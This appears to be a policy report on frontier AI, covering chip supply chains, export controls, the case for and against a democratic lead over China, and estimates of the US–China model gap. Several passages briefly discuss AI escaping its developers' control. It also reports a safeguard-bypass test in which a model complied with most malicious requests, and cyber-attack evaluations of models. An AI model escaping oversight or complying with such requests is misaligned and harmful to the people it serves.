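# Democratic control of frontier AI and coordination among allies

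## What frontier AI is built from and who controls it today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. All of them need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which are made through a supply chain that spans the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The question of democratic control is whether democratic states can keep control of this technology, and what they would have to agree on among themselves to do so.

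"Control" here means both a lead over rivals and accountability at home. The lead is the time a rival, in practice China, needs to match the best models of the United States and its allies. Accountability is the power of voters, legislatures and courts to constrain both AI companies and the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, argues for a lead on the ground that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules of AI. Anthropic sells frontier models and stands to gain from the policies it recommends. Its argument is also incomplete, because a lead determines only which countries the best models come from, not whether voters there have any say over them.

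### From a design to a finished chip

A frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, divides manufacturing into design, fabrication and packaging. The finished chips are then installed in servers, which go into data centres. The table follows one chip model through these stages, and its third column gives each firm's home government. The US government also claims power over many of the foreign firms through a rule explained later.

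| Step | Main firms | Home government | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei designs its own chips, years behind Nvidia's |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML; Tokyo Electron, Screen; Applied Materials, Lam Research | Netherlands; Japan; United States | Gaining in several tools, without advanced lithography |
| Chip production and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC makes less dense chips |
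| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | CXMT is only starting to produce in volume |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | A distant second |
| Training and access | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, months behind |

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and have other companies manufacture them. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. American firms also dominate the software that engineers use to design chips, with 96% of the market according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021. This dominance could make chip design a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms can perform that their governments can block everyone else, though Lin doubts how long it can remain one because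 software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than machines. Consistent with that doubt, the Chinese company Huawei designs a whole family of AI chips, called Ascend, and its main difficulties are in getting them manufactured. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

Chipmaking tools are the harder obstacle. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds machines for it. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can still produce chips close to the cutting edge, and ASML shares that market with Nikon of Japan. Other tools coat the silicon with a light-sensitive layer before printing, and on Lin's figures two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen,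 held 96% of the market for them. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research held 91% of the market for one important type of machine that lays down thin films of material. A chip factory therefore needs Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and any of the three governments can seriously disrupt its work.

The Dutch and Japanese governments have both restricted exports of extreme ultraviolet machines and some deep ultraviolet ones, but final control over ASML's exports is still disputed. In November 2026, the Dutch government called the US MATCH Act's reach over the company's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

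The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment gained market share in tools for polishing, etching and depositing material between 2019 and 2024, but it still describes lithography as a critical constraint. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

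Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, whichever company designed it, according to the annual AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026). Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use deep ultraviolet machines. To print fine features with them, it makes several passes over a single layer, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

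High-bandwidth memory is currently a tighter limit on China than lithography, though it receives less public attention. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, the memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one package, which gives Taiwan a second chokepoint.

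Chinese firms bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory while they could. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, when new US restrictions arrived. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, cannot yet replace that supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest would use slower memory, stockpiled memory or smuggled parts. Huawei's total output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

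China has the advantage at the start of the supply chain, where raw materials are mined and refined. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69% and of refining at almost 90%. Ore mined elsewhere is often refined in China. In 2023 the Chinese government restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, showing that it too can use its market position to apply pressure. The institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, even if other countries build alternatives. It also counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market.

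No democracy controls the whole AI supply chain. The United States has the leading chip designers and AI developers and a large part of the chipmaking equipment industry. But it relies on companies under other governments' jurisdiction for lithography, for fabrication and packaging, and for most high-bandwidth memory.

### How an export control works

An export control makes a sale abroad depend on a government's permission. In the United States the power rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers it for chips. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, distinguish four types of American control:

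- A list-based control covers a product by its technical description, so that an exporter may need a licence to ship it to certain countries.
- An end-user control covers a named buyer. The bureau keeps a register of such buyers, the Entity List, and Huawei is on it.
- An end-use control covers a purpose. An otherwise uncontrolled tool needs a licence if it will help to make advanced chips.
- A services control covers help. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence for any activity that supports advanced chip production in China.

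Much of US policy on AI chip exports depends on how officials judge licence applications. They used to presume that they would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's current chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption, for some chips, with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent third party in the United States must have tested the product. The H200 still needs a licence, but a sale that was close to impossible in 2025 became possible in January 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), reviewing the changes of 2025 and early 2026, observes that the government increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy, where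 it once used them mainly for national security.

A rule of this sort would normally stop at the border, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the US government require licenses for some goods that foreign companies make abroad. It applies when American technology or software went into the goods or into the equipment that produced them. In December 2024 the bureau extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. Its definition of "American-origin" includes chips made on American machines, so, as Allen and Goldston point out, it covers effectively every chip in the world.

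Despite this broad claim of jurisdiction, the United States still needs its allies. Most allied governments have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule or the Entity List. Their export laws grew out of international agreements on weapons, whose members add items only by unanimous consent. Yet Allen and Goldston find that these governments can generally restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment if they want to. So when an ally declines to match an American control, a lack of legal power is at most part of the reason. Its willingness and its capacity to enforce the rules also matter. American officials have recognized the need for allies from the start. After the first broad controls of October 2022, one official told Reuters that the controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined.

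### From data centre to paid access

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These are private companies under American law, and an ally that supplies indispensable machines to the supply chain gets no automatic claim on the resulting computers. China is better placed on energy, which Anthropic's own paper concedes is abundant and cheap there. Energy matters because a single AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

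The developer trains the model in the data centre, where thousands of chips process huge quantities of text and other data for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers little by little until its answers improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Chinese developers have the talent for this work but struggle with the hardware. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

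How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on what its developer does with the weights. Chinese companies have often published theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download and no government can recall. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models and sell access instead. Customers send questions over the internet to a model running in a data centre and receive only its answers. The large cloud companies sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way, according to Epoch AI. The seller can cut off any customer at any time, and a government with power over the seller can order it to do so.

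In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

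The order's effect on the Netherlands shows how the two meanings of control differ. Dutch voters can replace their government, and the Dutch parliament and courts can limit how ministries and companies in the country use AI. None of these powers could keep Mythos available in The Hague, even though ASML's machines are used early in the supply chain that produced it. The Netherlands had accountability at home but no lead in AI. The United States could cut off access because the leading developers were under its jurisdiction, regardless of whether a court could review the order or Congress could reverse it. A one-party state with the best models would have the same power over foreign users and would not have to answer to voters for using it.

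## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

The case for a democratic lead has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will be a main source of military and economic power.
2. AI can replace the soldiers, police and censors on whom repression depends, so autocracy could become permanent.
3. Democracies are more likely than autocracies to use AI under constraint.
4. Democracies can hold a lead long enough for it to matter.
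5. A lead gives them time to make AI safe, and better terms in negotiations with rivals.

Advocates conclude that democracies should build and defend a lead in AI. Each premise is an empirical claim, though much of the evidence does not exist yet. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that people should be able to remove their rulers, which few critics dispute. Critics instead dispute an assumption missing from the list, that the effort to get ahead will not itself cause disasters.

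### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stark version of the argument in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman quote the line in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a critique of racing to build superintelligence. In July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post for a democratic vision of AI over an authoritarian one.

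In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies pursue an "entente strategy", a term taken from a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its models quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As the remaining adversaries became more isolated, they would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

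He called the plan his current guess. He saw no strong reason to believe AI would favour democracy by itself, since better surveillance and propaganda are useful to autocrats. Democracies would therefore have to work for the outcome they wanted.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is a gloomier essay. It explains how AI could free a regime from depending on human enforcers, and adds that a lead would let democracies develop AI more carefully.

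In May 2026, Anthropic illustrated the argument with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and curbed distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its ability. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. Chinese companies find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the second, the United States has left loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them faster across its economy and army, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

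Anthropic offers the two scenarios as illustrations and assigns them no probabilities. They leave out some important possibilities, such as an American lead provoking a conflict, an American government abusing its advantage, or the two powers agreeing to slow down.

Both companies restated the case in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies mainly on the premise about constraint and describes the American lead in compute as a safety strategy. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) returns to the coalition, whose members would share chips and chipmaking tools and deny them to adversaries.

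### AI as a source of military and economic power

Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with perhaps ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. As a rough illustration, he suggests that a country facing such an opponent without comparable AI, or with AI three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

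Some evidence already supports a modest version of the premise, that AI will matter a great deal to armies and economies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used bugs like these to break into other countries' systems.

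The strong version of the argument is that AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for this. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

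Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is less worried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, reports his argument that countermeasures could thwart these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome.

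Amodei responds to the nuclear objection by arguing that powerful AI might detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. This claim is weaker than the premise. A possibility can justify precautions, but precaution is also a reason to avoid a race that might start a war.

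A sudden leap depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Amodei's view seems to have changed. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than one might imagine. By January 2026 he was worried about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of models designs the next and the leader pulls further ahead. If his earlier view was right, a lead of several months will probably stay that size.

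Even a large lead in models gives a country power only once its factories and armies put them to use. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that ideas still have to get through procurement and production. Anthropic partly agrees. It names four fronts of competition (the capability of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability), and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It would count against the premise if a country with models a year behind still matched the leader's economic and military gains, because the lead would then matter much less, even though AI would still be important.

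### Repression without human enforcers

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be and that AI would remove the limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A model that read all of a country's communications could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an early case. Chinese security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control ethnic minorities.

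One can accept all of this and still doubt that a democratic lead would help. The Chinese state built its system in Xinjiang without the best models in the world, and foreign companies' lead did not stop it. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the leading American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so the lead would delay automated repression in China by a year or two. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that several AI powers could balance one another abroad while each repressed its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

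His reply is that a sufficiently strong coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Chips matter here too, because a government needs compute both to train a model and to run it over a billion people's conversations. In 2024 he suggested that democracies could offer information and AI services that autocracies could not block. He imagined every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He said he was less confident about these political hopes than about his medical ones. If the political hopes came true, they would weaken the premise, since AI would help people resist as well as help rulers repress them.

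No one can observe permanence in advance, but the claim about enforcers can be checked against evidence now. The premise would look weaker if the governments with the most automated surveillance still needed as many police and informers as before, or still had to give way to mass protest. It would look stronger if they cut those forces and grew more stable. The premise gives democracies a reason to worry about conquest or coercion by such a state, but it is a much less convincing reason to expect that a democratic lead would free the people living under one.

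### Constraint in democracies and autocracies

OpenAI bases its case for democracies on public accountability, transparency, independent oversight and the ability to change course through elections. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

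That is a large difference in what a model will do for a criminal, but it doesn't show how a government would use AI, which is what the premise is about. American companies might build models that refuse to help with a bioweapon while American agencies use the same models to watch citizens.

Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power. Democracies have safeguards that normally prevent their armies and intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them. He says some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other states would also have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks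 to contain. A race makes this worse because it pushes a government to develop the system quickly and in secret, without public input.

Amodei proposes writing the constraints into law. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's own. He also suggests that a court or legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He thinks these proposals are necessary, which is some evidence that existing constraints are not enough.

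The premise is comparative, so a single abuse by a democracy wouldn't refute it. It would be seriously weakened by a pattern of abuses that courts and legislatures failed to stop, or by binding limits in China that its government obeyed. The facts about China are in dispute. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay in the Cairo Review, describes the companies building China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no link to the military. Anthropic wrote a year later that the Chinese army was already buying commercial AI and had used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If that is correct, Triolo's description no longer holds, regardless of what the companies intended.

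### What a lead would buy

Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now. That depends on how well they control chips, smuggling and distillation, and some analysts think espionage would soon erase any advantage.

It is also unclear how long a lead democracies would need. The gap in Amodei's image of Marines and swordsmen is three years, longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for. A shorter lead might be enough if AI were accelerating its own development, since a year would then contain far more progress. But a delay of a few months in a rival's access to chips would then also matter more, as would every mistake in enforcing the controls.

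Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Without a lead, according to Anthropic, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This argument seems right, though limited. A developer can accept a six-month delay if its rival is two years behind, but probably not if its rival is two months behind.

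But a lead gives companies time to be cautious without ensuring that they will be. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and one that pauses for safety may lose customers to a domestic competitor. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies within democracies. By his own account in January 2026, however, American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest regulation that Anthropic supported. The safety benefit of a lead therefore depends on domestic laws that would have to be passed separately.

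Anthropic's favourable scenario also fits poorly with the idea of a buffer. In it, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and American companies are still releasing models with sharply higher capabilities. They could do this while being much more cautious only if China's progress had slowed even more. Evidence that leading developers test no more thoroughly when their lead grows, or that governments are no more willing to regulate, would count against the premise.

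The claim about better terms has a similar problem. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Triolo argues that the measures used to secure that advantage have blocked progress on safety, because no rules can be globally acceptable without China. Both could be partly right, since a weaker party has more reason to accept an offer but may also refuse to talk while the stronger one is trying to hold it back. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for preventing biological weapons, which even dictatorships have reason to fear.

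### Whether the race creates the danger

Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what would happen if the United States tried to build superintelligence first.

The Chinese government would have to see the project as a threat to its existence, and would have a reason to sabotage it or to attack American data centres and chip plants before it was complete. By this argument, there are only three ways to avoid this danger. China might fail to understand the stakes, which contradicts the assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which its size makes almost impossible. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the United States can't count on winning.

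Even if the project survives, it would produce a decisive advantage only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is in theory when its developers are most likely to lose control of it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Even if the developers kept control, power would still be concentrated at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, although the argument for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The difference lies in how each state ranks the possible outcomes, here from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

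| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 4 | 4 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if its rival races, so both states have reason to keep holding back if inspections can assure each that the other is holding back too.

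Much then depends on whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That is hard to reconcile with how companies build frontier AI today, since they use the same kinds of chips to train models and serve paying customers, often in commercial data centres. Amodei, on the other side of the debate, argues that if all the companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

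Katzke and Futerman reject a race to superintelligence, but not the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. Anthropic says it dislikes the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. Still, its favourable scenario includes an "overwhelming" American advantage that deters aggression, and a government facing that advantage might not be reassured by the distinction between racing and keeping a lead. Katzke and Futerman single out Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that gives China and Russia reason to fear for their security.

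The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark objected to the entente idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). His concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the competition for AGI a "suicide race" because he thinks developers will build it before anyone knows how to control it, and both sides will then lose, whoever finishes first. He argues that committing democracies to scale quickly, as the entente would, virtually guarantees that China will do the same and that both will cut corners.

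Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Companies would have to prove that a system was safe before deploying it, as drug companies do, and AGI would have to wait until someone could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow. For that to happen, both governments must believe that continuing the race would probably lead to uncontrolled AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

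Amodei accepts that AI might escape human control, and he writes that the need for care is "in genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead. He and Tegmark disagree mostly about how likely this loss of control is. Which country builds the first AGI matters a great deal if developers will probably keep control of it, but hardly at all if they will almost certainly lose control. Evidence about how reliably developers can control increasingly capable models is therefore at least as relevant to the argument for a democratic lead as evidence about China.

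Another dispute is whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues write that a narrative of an AI race has taken hold in the United States. They cite, among others, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues of technology companies' role as "power brokers" in that narrative. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Yet Rendall and colleagues find that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race could help push China into one. Anthropic calls China's leaders highly motivated to make the country the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars they have put into AI and chips. The two accounts are compatible if China wants AI mainly for its economy and army and isn't trying to reach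 superintelligence first. How China spends the money would be better evidence of its aims than the total.

Racing remains dangerous even if a decisive advantage is doubtful. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so rivals may misjudge who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. Triolo gives the example of Taiwan. If Beijing believed, even wrongly, that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

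In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different practical conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled armed forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops. Some of this is compatible with defending a lead, but the strategy gives less weight to being first.

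### The companies' interest in the argument

Both companies would probably earn more if governments acted on their advice. Anthropic asks Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, to deter distillation, and to promote American AI abroad. These measures may well help democracies, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, protect its models from copying, and enlarge its market. Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing the same month Amodei published his policy essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). In its report on his January essay, The Decoder said that critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

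A related complaint is that AI companies describe the race as inevitable while taking part in it. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* says that Amodei treats the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He may have changed his position because of what he has since learned about AI and China, or because of the interests of the company he now runs, and the public record isn't enough to tell which.

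None of this makes the premises false. Triolo puts the cost of American controls to chipmakers and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so those companies also have a financial reason to want a different policy. It makes more sense to check the companies' figures against outside sources and to see whether the companies also support rules that go against their own interests.

The two companies differ on that test. OpenAI says democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for AI. Its proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks to the public. Anthropic's detailed proposal covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500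 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small competitors would be exempt, so this part of its programme is harder to explain as an attempt to shut them out.

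## How the lead over China is held and how it leaks

Frontier AI needs energy, talent and compute, and China lags seriously only in compute, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. Democracies can therefore hold a lead only if they keep a large advantage in chips and that advantage produces better models.

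### How chip limits become a lead in models

Controls on finished chips reduce what Chinese companies can buy. Controls on high-bandwidth memory reduce the number of good chips that Huawei can assemble. Controls on chipmaking tools keep SMIC from printing dense circuits in volume, and these controls depend heavily on allied governments. Chhabra attributes the shortage of chips to the shortage of tools.

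A developer with fewer chips can't train as large a model. This matters because models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The developer also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to improve its methods. It serves fewer customers too, so it earns less to spend on the next model. Anthropic argues that the effect compounds, because more compute leads to better algorithms and developers increasingly use strong models to build the next ones.

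Evidence from inside Chinese companies supports the link between computing power and AI progress. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

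### How far behind Chinese models are

To express the lead in months, analysts usually find the date when the best American model matched the current best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The model data run through December 2025.

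CAISI (2026) measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI used a method from school examinations that assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting this to all the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

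DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, and the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests deserve more weight. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup.

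The lead over China became less clear on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

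Several widely reported figures give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. None of these percentages converts directly into a lead in time, because on a test where every good model scores above 90%, two or three points can separate models a generation apart.

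scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, shows how much the choice of index matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. But 58% of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and its authors set the weights by hand. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for difficulty, a preliminary score put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 was also weaker than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test.

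Cyber tests showed a larger difference. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The evaluators also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target with about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 with none. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, but that field has direct military uses.

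All these figures measure past gaps. A forward-looking measure is how long China will take to match today's best American model, which is longer when the leader has just made a jump. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in about March 2027, 11 months after its release. Projections based only on the faster-moving Chinese companies give just under nine months.

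Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models in July. If Chinese companies hold back less, the real lead is longer than public comparisons show.

### How large the compute gap is

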